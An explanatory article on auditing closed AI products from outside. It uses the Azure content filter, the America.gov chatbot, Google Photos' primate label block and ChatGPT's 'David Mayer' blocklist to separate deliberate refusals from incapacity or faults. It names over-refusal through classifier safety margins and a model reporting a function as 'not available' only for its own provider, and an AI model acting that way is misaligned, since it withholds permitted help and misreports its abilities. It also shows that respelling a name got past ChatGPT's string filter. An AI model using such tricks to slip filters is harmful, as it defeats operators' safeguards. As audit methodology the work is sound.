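# Telling deliberate abstention from incapacity when auditing a closed AI product

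## Why an AI product may not answer

A closed AI product is a chatbot, assistant or other service whose owner keeps the model, code and logs private. People outside the company type something in and read what comes back, which is usually an answer. Otherwise they get a non-answer, which is any refusal, deflection, error or empty result.

Journalists, researchers and regulators often need to know why a chatbot did not answer a question. The company may have instructed the chatbot to avoid the subject, the chatbot may have no information about the subject, or a server may have sent the question to the wrong place. The reason matters because a company has to defend a ban but only has to repair a broken server. Outsiders investigate with a black-box audit, which uses only inputs and outputs, without access to code, logs or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This is hard largely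 because many separate parts sit between input and output, and almost any of them can stop an answer.

### One question on its way through

In *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Rota (2026) described a patient-facing voice assistant that drew only on public-health documents. The assistant answered "Are vaccines safe?" but consistently returned an error for "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" before the language model had written anything.

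An input filter was responsible. Such filters are usually safety classifiers, separate automated checks that can block or redirect a request or an answer. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service hosts AI models for other firms, runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through a set of them. When an input filter blocks a prompt, a developer using the model through an API, an interface for sending requests between programs, receives an error code. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records one from the same Azure filter, for the question "How do I hunt down a human?" The parent on the clinic's website sees whatever the clinic's programmers chose to display for such an error.

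A filter may also check more than the user's question. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Anthropic's assistant Claude, the company's checks extend to memory, files, web search results and connected apps. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a check.

The router then picks the model that will reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the safety document for a model released in August 2025, described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes. Smaller "mini" models took over once a user reached a usage limit. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was also testing a system that moved single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to another model (statement reproduced in Willison,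 2025). A router seldom refuses a question itself, but it can send the question to a model that refuses or to one that can't answer it. The user then sees an ordinary-looking reply, with or without a notice that the model changed.

The chosen model receives the question together with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's message. Rota's system prompt told the model not to debate misinformation, not to expand on unsupported claims and to refer people to health professionals where appropriate. A model that followed these instructions very literally might only tell the parent to ask a nurse. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) represents an assistant as a function, f: (S, I) → O, which turns a system prompt S and input messages I into an output O. The auditor writes I and reads O but usually cannot see S.

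The model itself may also decline for two broad reasons: it lacks the knowledge or skill to do the task, or it has learned in training that it should not. The wording of a reply is a poor guide to which reason applies. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) recorded a model that readily assessed outside companies but called the function "not available" when the subject was its own provider. Lee studied a single conversation of 86 turns, which is too little to show how common the pattern is, and leaves its cause open.

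Many assistants also depend on tools such as a search engine, a file reader or a document store. If a clinic's assistant may use only the clinic's own documents, and none of them cover autism, a parent who asks about it gets an apology instead of an answer. Safety checks can also interrupt tool use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, says a monitor for unauthorized actions may pause a task. Users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may then get a request to review the action, but a task run through the API stops.

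An output filter can block an answer even when the model has produced a good one. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, when a filter blocks a reply from Google's Gemini models, it empties the content field and gives the model no feedback. The model therefore has no record of the block if a user asks why it said nothing. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply midway, leaving only part of it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that content may be delayed and then may not appear at all.

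AI products store some replies in advance, including prewritten refusals, scripts for common queries and earlier answers that they reuse to save computation. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) count a refusal as canned when several different prompts return identical text. They assume that canned refusals and errors come from a filter and that freely worded refusals come from training. This assumption is sensible, but a stored answer can also appear by mistake, for instance when the system matches a new question to the wrong old one.

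Researchers who run the whole pipeline can count what each part does. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter called Jev blocked 24 harmless test questions at the input, and the model behind it refused three more. From outside, these look like 27 refusals by one chatbot. Zhang, Guan and colleagues point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) that an evaluator can separate the two counts because they know the fixed text that the filter emits. Someone probing from outside doesn't know that text.

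The parts of an AI product may belong to different companies. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four arrangements for filters: Amazon sells a configurable layer, OpenAI offers developers a free classifier they can call, Google lets developers set a threshold for each category of harm, and Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers, out of view. The parent's non-answer could therefore come from the clinic's instructions, the cloud provider's filter or the model developer's training.

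### Abstention, incapacity, failure and the cases between

In deliberate abstention, an AI product gives no answer, or a weakened one, because of a rule or training choice its owner made. For example, the owner may have told it to send every autism question to a nurse. Silent degradation occurs when the owner deliberately makes an answer worse without telling the user. Incapacity, or a capability gap, means the system lacks the knowledge, skill, tool or input the task needs. A routing failure occurs when an unintended fault sends a request to the wrong model, server or stored answer.

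This division has no good place for policy routing, in which the owner deliberately sends a request to another model because of the request's topic or assessed risk. Anthropic does this openly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Opus 5 is then the fallback, the model that answers after a request to the chosen model has been declined. If Opus 5 gets the biology wrong, the error is due to incapacity in a model that the user didn't choose and that received the request because of a policy.

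A misfire occurs when a deliberate filter catches a request that its owner did not mean to catch. Showing that a rule caused the missing answer, meaning that the product would have answered without the rule, therefore doesn't show that the vendor intended it. Showing intent requires separate evidence of what people at the company wanted.

An AI product may block a request even when its developer has no objection to it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic foresaw and accepted that this would block some harmless programming work, though it had nothing against the work itself. The same post describes how, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals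 off two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

Sometimes the rule comes from someone other than the vendor. Noels and colleagues cite research in which Western models avoided topics that China prohibits when prompted in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese. Censorship of the models' training text probably caused this. Noels and colleagues add that outsiders often cannot assess intent, and their use of the word "censorship" does not require intent.

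Now let the clinic's assistant reply to the parent, "I can't help with that." Every cause fits.

| Cause | What happened before the reply | What might bring an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate abstention | The clinic's system prompt sends all autism questions to a nurse | The same model without the clinic's instructions |
| Incapacity | None of the assistant's documents covers autism | A document that does |
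| Routing failure | A fault passed the question to the appointment-booking bot | Another try once the fault has cleared |
| Policy routing | A risk check handed the question to a smaller model, which declined | Access to the original model |
| Misfire | A filter meant for people spreading a falsehood caught a parent checking one | The same question in neutral words |

### What an auditor can change

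An outsider can try some of those remedies, and a black-box audit consists mostly of doing so. The easiest thing to change is the wording. Auditors look for a matched control, a question as similar as possible to the tested one but without the feature they suspect of causing the non-answer. Rota's two questions come fairly close, since both were put to the same bot on the same general subject and only one mentioned autism.

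Changing the language is almost as easy, but the result is harder to interpret because the change can affect both the system's ability to answer and the rules it applies. Google Cloud's description of "OTHER", its catch-all code for a blocked prompt, includes a reminder that Gemini does not support every language.

The account matters more than many testers expect. OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and its *Safety overview* (2026) also describes separate boundaries for users under 18. Anthropic considers "account trust signals". Two people can therefore send the same sentence and get different results even when the product is working properly. Location can also matter because laws and availability differ between countries. An auditor can connect from another country, but that doesn't change the auditor's nationality, which was the deciding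 factor in the June order.

Products also change over time under the same name. OpenAI's release notes record an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026. Three days later, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged, so a result from the app may not hold for the API. Anthropic's automatic model switching, for example, is on by default in its apps, but API customers have to set it up. Noels and colleagues' existing Gemini data came from the API with the optional filters off, so they reran every prompt at the default settings to approximate what ordinary users encounter. The model version also matters, because Opus 5.5 hands some biology questions to another model and Opus 5 does not.

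When changing the conditions doesn't change the product's behavior, that is also evidence about the cause, though often weak. In *Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user saw a debug panel that listed one model as requested and a smaller one as serving the reply. The mismatch remained after the user tried another proxy, logged in again, cleared cookies and started a new chat. This makes a stale cookie a less likely cause, but a usage limit, a policy or a server fault could still explain the mismatch.

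Outsiders cannot vary, and normally cannot see, the model's weights, the filter's thresholds, the risk label on an account, the logs, or the discussions in which staff settled on a rule. OpenAI asks people who report repeated wrongful blocks to send the exact message, the model, the product, the time with its time zone, and the request ID. It is useful for auditors to record the same details, since they give the vendor something specific to confirm or deny.

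### Comparing the causes

An observation helps identify the cause only if it is more likely under one cause than under the others. Observation E favors cause A over cause B when P(E | A), the probability of seeing E if A is the true cause, is greater than P(E | B). The ratio of the two probabilities gives the strength of the evidence.

By that standard, "I can't help with that" is almost no evidence of which cause is at work, since all five readily produce it. Getting that reply twenty times over a week makes a passing fault less likely, but a ban and a missing document would both last the week. If the bot answers "Are vaccines safe?", a general outage is less likely, because it should have stopped that question too. The answer doesn't show whether the bot is banned from discussing autism or lacks a document on it. Rota's error code does, because it came from a content filter, which a missing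 document would not set off. Rota could see the code only as the bot's operator, so it would not be available to a patient.

At that point there is good evidence that a rule caused the block, but not that Microsoft intended it. Repeating the question further is useless because the filter returns the same error whether the block is deliberate or accidental. Similar questions might help. If the filter blocks the worried parent's question but passes a flat assertion that vaccines cause autism, the block looks accidental. Otherwise the evidence has to come from Microsoft. A Microsoft moderator and a volunteer replied to Rota on the forum. Both attributed the block to a false positive, though neither had seen the log of a blocked request. The volunteer advised Rota to record the request ID and open a support ticket.

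## The America.gov chatbot that answered, refused and answered again

Rota's assistant consistently failed on the autism question, but the US government's chatbot at America.gov answered questions about the 2020 election, refused them, and then answered them again within about 30 hours. Outsiders could therefore compare the chatbot's behavior at different times, which rules out some explanations, though fewer than some headlines implied.

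President Donald Trump launched America.gov on Tuesday, September 29, 2026. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the federal General Services Administration (GSA) runs the site, and the White House's National Design Studio built it. The chatbot answers questions using information from about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer. It runs on two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

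### Thirty hours of answers and refusals

On Tuesday morning, Associated Press (AP) reporters asked the chatbot about subjects on which Trump's claims conflict with federal records. It replied that official sources did not show fraud on a scale that changed the 2020 result, and it attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. ABC News' copy of the AP story, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), reports both replies. *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) describes another early answer, which said Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232 and cited the National Archives.

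Trump was still speaking at the launch event when the AP asked about the election again. This time the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when reporters asked whether Trump had ever faced impeachment or a felony conviction. The refusals had begun by noon Eastern time, when ABC News published this version of the story.

Reports from that afternoon conflict. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) describes asking the chatbot in the morning about Trump's claim that grocery prices had come down. It responded with official price data that contradicted the claim. By the afternoon it refused the question, and by the evening it was answering "these kinds of questions" again. But Marc Elias, founder of the voting-rights news site Democracy Docket, got answers that afternoon when he asked about Trump's attacks on elections.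 In Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies*, he called the answers more truthful than any actual person working for Trump. Neither writer gives exact times, so Elias may have asked before or after the refusals that Legum saw.

The chatbot was refusing again on Wednesday morning. At about 9:15, Avery Lotz of Axios asked who had won in 2020, and it replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." It also refused questions about the January 6 attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace, both of which it had answered on Tuesday (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). An editor in New Jersey asked the same questions and also got refusals, but the chatbot told a colleague in northwest Arkansas that Biden had won. Another colleague, in Jacksonville, Florida, asked the election question plainly and also asked what federal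 sources say, and got different responses.

CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale also reported that on Wednesday the chatbot declined a question it had answered the day before, along with questions on "numerous other topics", according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). On Tuesday it had told him that Trump did not inherit the worst inflation in history, because the rate was 3 percent when Trump took office in January 2025.

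The news agency AFP got a different result when it asked about inflation. In AFP's report, published in The Straits Times as *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot refused on Wednesday to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Dale and AFP asked about slightly different claims, possibly hours apart.

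By the time Lotz published at 4:47 that afternoon, the chatbot was again answering that Biden won in 2020, that Obama was born in Hawaii and that people broke into the Capitol on January 6.

### What officials disclosed

The White House answered questions about the chatbot without explaining the refusals. On Tuesday it sent CNN an unsigned email, which Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) covered that evening. The email promised updates with "more features, resources, and the most accurate information from the federal government", but it came before Wednesday's refusals, so it couldn't have explained them. On Wednesday the White House gave Axios a similar statement, saying America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources".

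"Updated" could refer to a new rule on political questions, but a press office might send the same sentence about any website in its first week. The statement doesn't establish whether anyone changed the chatbot's instructions. The GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the site's guardrails, the rules and filters that limit its answers. The lack of an immediate response is neither a refusal to comment nor evidence of what the guardrails contain.

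In a report updated on October 1, AFP still described it as unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. Coverage up to then had included no leaked system prompt and no technical explanation from the government.

Some headlines were more definite than the reporting. Fortune ran the same AP story by Weissert (2026) as *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, and its editors added that the White House then "made the chatbot stop answering". Weissert wrote only that the site "began modifying its answers". Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, and Raw Story changed this to "reprogrammed" in its headline.

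The chatbot's own account helps little. It told Lotz that it could not "share or reconstruct internal instructions". This suggests that it has instructions, as nearly every such product does, but doesn't reveal what they contain. There is also reason to distrust what the chatbot says about itself. Anyone who typed "play Minecraft" got a bureaucratic rewrite of the video game's closing poem, apparently a joke by the site's builders. Dent (2026), in *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist*, found that the chatbot would then deny having produced it.

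### What the earlier answers rule out

A before-and-after comparison uses the product's own earlier behavior as the control. On Tuesday morning the chatbot could find the 2020 election result, state it correctly and cite a source. The result did not change overnight, and a government search tool is unlikely to have lost access to the National Archives. Lack of knowledge is therefore a very poor explanation for Wednesday's refusal, especially since the chatbot was answering again that afternoon.

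A temporary loss of ability is harder to rule out. The document search could have broken down for a few hours, leaving a chatbot restricted to official sources with nothing to answer from. But it would then more likely have said that it found no information, and instead it cited politics when it refused. A search failure also wouldn't easily explain why the Arkansas colleague got an answer the same morning.

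The comparison covers only questions asked both before and during the refusals. Those about the election result, January 6, Obama's birthplace and grocery prices all qualify. The AP reported refusals but no earlier answers on impeachment and the felony convictions. Both are matters of public record and the chatbot could probably have answered, but that is an inference from its answers to similar questions.

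Even where the comparison works, it shows only that something other than knowledge changed. Between Tuesday morning and Wednesday morning, the staff could have edited the system prompt, added a filter or shifted traffic from one model to the other. The person asking, the wording and the location often changed too. An earlier correct answer fits all of these explanations equally well, so it can't show which rule or fault caused the later refusal.

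### Four explanations

Many people suspected a changed system prompt. If someone added an instruction to avoid politics, refusals should start abruptly, affect a whole family of questions and reach every user. The AP's experience fits this well, because the same question got a different response within one event and related questions got the same refusal. The phrase "political commentary" appeared in refusals to both Axios and AFP, which suggests a common instruction. The rest of each sentence varied, as you would expect from a model paraphrasing an instruction but not from a filter returning fixed text.

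A single lasting edit doesn't explain the answers on Tuesday evening, the mixed results on Wednesday morning or the return of answers that afternoon. Edits alone could produce the whole sequence only if staff turned the refusals on, off, on and off again in about 30 hours. That is possible in a launch week, when developers often make quick repairs, but no one has reported it.

**Chance variation** could explain the changes without any edits. A language model chooses each word partly at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get an answer once and a refusal the next time. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal Office of Personnel Management, told Lotz that politically charged factual questions might be borderline cases of what the model treats as "too political", so the response could fall on either side "purely probabilistically".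 This easily explains Arkansas and Jacksonville, as well as an inflation question that the chatbot answered for AFP but not for Dale.

Chance alone is a weaker explanation for why refusals came in runs. Lotz and the New Jersey editor asked three questions each and got six refusals. If every question had an independent, even chance of being refused, that would happen once in 64 tries. A higher refusal rate would make the run less surprising, but it would make Tuesday morning's answers harder to explain. Chance also doesn't explain why the model would treat Obama's birthplace or the price of groceries as borderline. Nesting's account seems to need some rule about politics, from either a system prompt or training, that would make these questions borderline.

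The site may also have split its traffic between Gemini and Grok, with one model answering election questions and the other refusing them. People asking at the same moment would then have gotten different results, which fits the Axios staff's experience on Wednesday morning. The split would also need to have changed to explain the swings from mostly answers to mostly refusals and back. Heavy launch-day traffic could have changed it, or the site could have decided to send political questions to the stricter model, which would be policy routing. None of the reporters could tell which model had written a given reply.

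America.gov discloses that it may cache, or store, some answers for up to two hours. After a change to the prompt, some users could therefore keep seeing old answers while others saw new refusals. Caching might explain a morning with both answers and refusals, but it can't have caused the first refusal, because a cache only repeats what the system has already produced. The two-hour limit also means that caching can't by itself explain the same reply appearing at noon on Tuesday and again on Wednesday morning.

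However, a cache can make chance refusals look like policy. Suppose the model refuses a question 30 percent of the time. Without a cache, about three of ten people who ask will get a refusal. With a shared cache, all ten may receive a copy of the first reply, so 30 percent of the time all ten get refusals and conclude that someone has banned the subject. This also weakens the calculation for Axios. If the New Jersey editor's three refusals were copies of Lotz's, there were only three independent results, and the probability of getting them by chance rises from one in 64 to one in eight.

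A combination of explanations seems to fit the record best. A loosely worded instruction to avoid political commentary, added on Tuesday during the launch, would account for the sudden change the AP saw. Chance, caching or differences between the models could then have decided each borderline question. This is far from proven. The instruction might have been there from the start, and Tuesday's first users might have got answers by chance. No outlet reported a refusal before the AP did, but at that point a government chatbot declining to discuss politics would hardly have been news.

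Establishing the motive is a further step. The refusals began while the chatbot was publicly contradicting the president, which is some evidence of a deliberate response. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the result could come from chance, but that guardrails could also be aligning the output with what the president or his party wants. But an official who only wanted to keep a benefits website out of politics might have written the same instruction. The unwelcome answers also returned on Wednesday afternoon, which would be odd if someone had firmly decided to suppress them.

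### A test that would have separated them

The reporters were covering a launch and had no reason to run an experiment, but a small one would have told them much more. Testers in several cities would work from a fixed list of questions, each paired with a control, such as who won the presidential election in 2020 and who won in 2012, or where Obama was born and where George W. Bush was born. They would ask every question every 15 minutes for at least two days, in a new browser session each time. They would record the full reply, its links, the time and time zone, the location, the browser and how long the reply took.

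The testers would ask each question twice, once in exactly the same words and once reworded, such as "Which candidate took the presidency in 2020?" A cache could return a stored reply to an exact repeat, but rewording the question should usually force a new one. Some caches match questions by meaning, so the testers would also need to compare replies more than two hours apart.

| Explanation | What the log should show |
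|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Refusals jump at one moment in every city, including for new phrasings |
| Chance variation | A steady mix of answers and refusals at all hours, even for identical questions |
| Two models | Two recognizable styles of reply, with refusals concentrated in one |
| Stored answers | Word-for-word repeats that end within two hours, while new phrasings get different replies |

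Smaller changes take more questions to detect. If refusals rose from 10 percent to 90 percent, 20 fresh questions before and 20 after would make the change obvious. A rise from 40 to 60 percent would take roughly 100 in each period, by the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. Cached copies wouldn't count toward either total.

The testers could also ask Gemini and Grok the same questions through their APIs, without America.gov's instructions. If both models named Biden every time, the refusals probably came from something the site had added. This check is imperfect because the site may use different model versions or settings.

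The controls would also help identify the motive. If the chatbot refused to name the winner of any election, it would be following a broad rule about politics. If it named the winner in 2016 and 2024, which Trump won, but not in 2020, it would be much harder to defend as neutral.

The log still wouldn't show whether the change came from an edited prompt or from a new filter that took effect at the same moment, or who ordered it. The dated versions of the system prompt and filter settings would show this, along with any messages in which staff discussed them. The GSA is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can at least request its records, which they can't do with a private vendor.

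## Blocked words: gorillas in Google Photos and one name in ChatGPT

The White House's statements did not settle what caused America.gov's refusals. Google and OpenAI said more about two older cases, in which users kept getting nothing back for particular words. Their explanations let us check how much outsiders had worked out from testing alone.

### Searching for gorillas

Google Photos, launched in May 2015, recognizes what is in a user's pictures, so a search for "dog" can find photos that nobody labeled by hand. That year Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, complained on Twitter that the app kept labeling photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologized and, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), said its training data had included too few photos of Black people. An executive announced that the app would stop applying the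 label "gorilla" to groups of photos while Google worked on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

WIRED tested those fixes in 2018 by searching a photo library with many animals in it. Đuđić Kalinin reports in *There, I fixed it* that the app did well with all kinds of species but found nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It did find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans. Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier* adds that some kinds of monkey turned up if the searcher left "monkey" off the end of their names.

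Incapacity doesn't explain that last result well. The app could find the monkeys, so it had evidently recognized them, and it failed only when the search contained a certain word. Google confirmed to WIRED that it had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three words more recently. A spokesperson said image labeling was "still early" and "nowhere near perfect".

WIRED's searches for people are harder to interpret. "African American" returned only a photo of a grazing antelope, and "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of people. Đuđić Kalinin counts this as another restriction, but the words Google confirmed removing were all names for primates. These searches also returned photos, and the app seems to have matched "black" to the photo rather than the person. Google may have set the app not to sort people by race, or may never have trained it to, and either would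 produce these results.

The New York Times tested Google's and Apple's photo apps in 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects.

| Test | What the app found | What it did not find | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2018 (WIRED) | Many animals, including baboons and orangutans | Anything for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey" | Confirmed blocking the four words |
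| Google Photos, 2023 (New York Times) | Cats and kangaroos | Gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans, monkeys | Confirmed blocking labels for all monkeys and apes |
| Apple Photos, 2023 (New York Times) | Particular animals other than primates | Most primates | Declined to comment |

The cats and kangaroos served as matched controls. Because the app found them, the explanation for what it missed must be specific to primates. If it had missed the cats and kangaroos too, the obvious conclusion would have been that it couldn't search for animals or hadn't finished processing the photos.

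The app probably didn't miss all five of the primates that the Times searched for by chance. If it ordinarily misses one kind of animal in five, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125. That figure is too low, because primates look alike and software that is weak on one is likely to be weak on the others. An app that was bad at recognizing primates in general would produce the same five failures as a deliberate block.

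In 2018 Google Photos could find baboons and orangutans. Five years later it could not, although image recognition had improved a great deal, so Google had probably widened its block. WIRED and the Times used different photos, which makes the comparison loose, but Google's account supports this explanation. By 2023 the company described a ban on labeling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

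Google adopted the rule because of a kind of incapacity. An app can be very good at finding gorillas and still, once in many thousands of photos, put the label on a person. Google could not rule out that rare error, so it blocked the label. A search for gorillas reveals the rule, but measuring how often the model makes that error would require a large set of photos of people and the unblocked model, which only Google has.

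Apple's case is less certain. Apple hadn't banned the word "gorilla" from the search box, because its app did return pictures in which the word appeared, such as a photo of Gorilla Tape. The app lacked a label for the animal, which Apple may have removed or never included. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) describes the same failure four years earlier, on an iPhone that held gorilla photos. But other common words had also returned nothing, so that one search was weak evidence of a block. The Times's successful searches for other animals make a block much more likely, though Apple has not confirmed one and there is no earlier successful search for gorillas to compare.

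Both companies' apps showed users an empty result, the same as someone with no gorilla photos would see. Users could notice a problem only if they knew the photos were there.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the gorilla search since 2023. Google has rebuilt much of the search since then, adding searches in everyday language and a conversational mode, Ask Photos, that runs on Gemini. In July 2026, people who had opted into Ask Photos gained a way to switch between Gemini's results and the classic search, according to *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026). Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as still in place "nearly a decade later", but the page is undated, so it is weak evidence about the app in December 2026. Anyone with a few gorilla photos could check in minutes whether the block remains. They would need to try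 both modes, because a block on the old labels may not carry over to Gemini.

### The name that stopped ChatGPT

Over the weekend before December 2, 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot could not write "David Mayer". A reporter running tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that if the name appeared anywhere in a message, even midway through a conversation, ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat.

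Users soon found five more names with the same effect. They were Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain; Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority; and David Faber, whose inclusion nobody could explain.

One early theory was that the name was a "glitch token", which would make the error a fault in the model itself. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a glitch token is one that appeared so rarely in training that it makes the model behave strangely. Some commenters suggested this in a forum thread, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, and others gave good reasons to doubt it. Most models would split the name into at least two tokens, "David Mayer" is common on the internet, and earlier glitch tokens had not caused this error message.

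The other main theory was a blocklist, a list of forbidden strings (exact sequences of characters) that a program checks for. If ChatGPT used one, small changes to a name should get past it, and they did. Felton (2024), in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"*, found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer". It would also repeat "David de Rothschild", although many people online believed that the environmentalist and banking heir David Mayer de Rothschild was behind the block. Sewell (2024), in *Solved*, reported that "Brian Hood" went through if it included a middle name, a middle initial or a dot.

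These near misses matter because a model trained not to discuss a certain person would probably avoid that person under other versions of the name too. It would also be unlikely to fail on a harmless request to repeat two words. A program that matches characters, by contrast, checks only the spelling, so changing one letter is enough to get past it.

Sewell concluded that OpenAI was using regular expressions, text patterns that a program can search for, and noted that Sewell's own company filters content the same way. This is a reasonable guess, but Sewell had not seen the code, and a plain list of names would have had the same effect.

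Auditors can calculate how likely the result of an exact-string test would be by chance. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to repeat "David Mayer" ten times and "David Meyer" ten times, each in a new chat, and gets ten errors, all for "Mayer". If the spelling made no difference, the chance of all ten errors occurring with "Mayer" would be one in 184,756. Twenty short messages are therefore enough to show that the exact string matters.

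The point where the replies broke off suggested that the check was on ChatGPT's output. In one attempt by the software tester Michael Bolton, the reply stopped after "David". Bolton (2024), in *Voldemort Syndrome*, inferred that a separate filter was cutting off the answer as the model wrote it. The 404 Media report describes a better test, in which the user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The error still appeared, even though only the answer would have contained the forbidden string. An input filter searching for "David Mayer" would have missed that question.

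Bolton suspected there might be an input filter as well, because asking about the name directly also failed. But the answer to a direct question usually repeats the name, so an output filter could explain both results.

Some people had suggested that ChatGPT was avoiding Akhmed Chatayev, a terrorist who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. When a commenter in the forum thread asked about Chatayev, ChatGPT discussed him freely by name and threw an error only when it began to give his aliases. This suggests that the ban was on the string "David Mayer" rather than on Chatayev himself.

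An abrupt stop is evidence of a blocklist when it keeps happening at the same string but not at nearby strings. A single stop is weak evidence. Another commenter saw an answer about a poem break off mid-sentence and then appear in full after a refresh, as might happen with a dropped connection.

The API provided the clearest comparison. Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps, not the API, and NDTV reported that a user named Marcel Samyn had gotten the name through the API without difficulty. OpenAI's models could therefore write "David Mayer". Unless the app was running a model with a defect that the API's models lacked, the block had to be in the software OpenAI had put around the model.

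404 Media also used a matched control to test whether OpenAI was blocking people because of their connection with The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against the company. The lawsuit cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. The reporter tried the names of various other writers it cites, and none caused an error, so being cited in the lawsuit was not enough to get a name blocked.

### A filter that caught the wrong name

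The block on "David Mayer" seems to have ended on Monday, December 2. Felton was still getting the error that day, but it had gone by the time Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* was written. OpenAI then told The Guardian, in a statement quoted by ZME Science, that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and stopped it from appearing in responses.

If that account is right, OpenAI built the filter on purpose but did not mean it to catch this name. Before the company commented, outsiders had established that the model could write the name and that something in the app was removing it, but they could not have known whether the name was blocked by mistake.

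A later test gives OpenAI's account some support. When Entrepreneur tried the names again, ChatGPT responded to the question about David Mayer by asking which of several people the user meant, but the other five names still produced errors. OpenAI had evidently kept the filter and removed one entry, as a company correcting a mistake would. But a company that had blocked the name deliberately and regretted the publicity might have done the same. The main evidence that the block was a mistake is therefore OpenAI's own statement.

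It is also plausible because nobody found a David Mayer with a reason to be on the list. De Rothschild told The Guardian that he had never asked for his name to be removed or had any contact with the company. Others suggested a theater historian named David Mayer, who had once been confused with Chatayev on terrorist watch lists, but he had died in 2023 at 94.

Even a correct entry in such a list affects people its owner did not have in mind. Bolton estimated from name frequencies that about 1,000 people in the United States are called David Mayer, and pointed out that none of them could have used ChatGPT to write a résumé under that name. The entry for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had the same effect on other people with his name. The safety classifiers in newer products also make mistakes, but they classify requests by meaning, and changing one letter is seldom enough to avoid a block.

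The dated tests of the other five names seem to end in December 2024. On December 9, Sewell still described "Brian Hood" as a blocked name. OpenAI has changed the models behind ChatGPT many times since, but if the filter was outside the model, those changes would not have removed it. Only a new test could show whether those names still cause errors.

### Who put the names there

None of these tests shows who added a name or why. Users would have gotten the same error whether an employee typed the name in after a lawyer's letter or an automated tool picked it up from a complaint form. Anyone looking for a motive had to infer it from what the named people had said and done in public.

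Hood has the best-documented grievance. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case, although according to his lawyers he had reported the bribes. The timing is also consistent with a link between his complaint and the block, because a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT began failing on his name about a month after he threatened to sue. Accounts differ even on how his dispute ended. Willison wrote that Hood settled with OpenAI out of court, while Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, wrote that he had apparently dropped the suit in February 2024.

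Turley had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, but he told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that ChatGPT "never reached out to me". Scorza had posted about using the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted. Zittrain said he had never submitted such a request, and according to Felton he had known about the error "for a while". Sewell's explanation that all of them had tried to sue OpenAI is therefore wrong for at least two.

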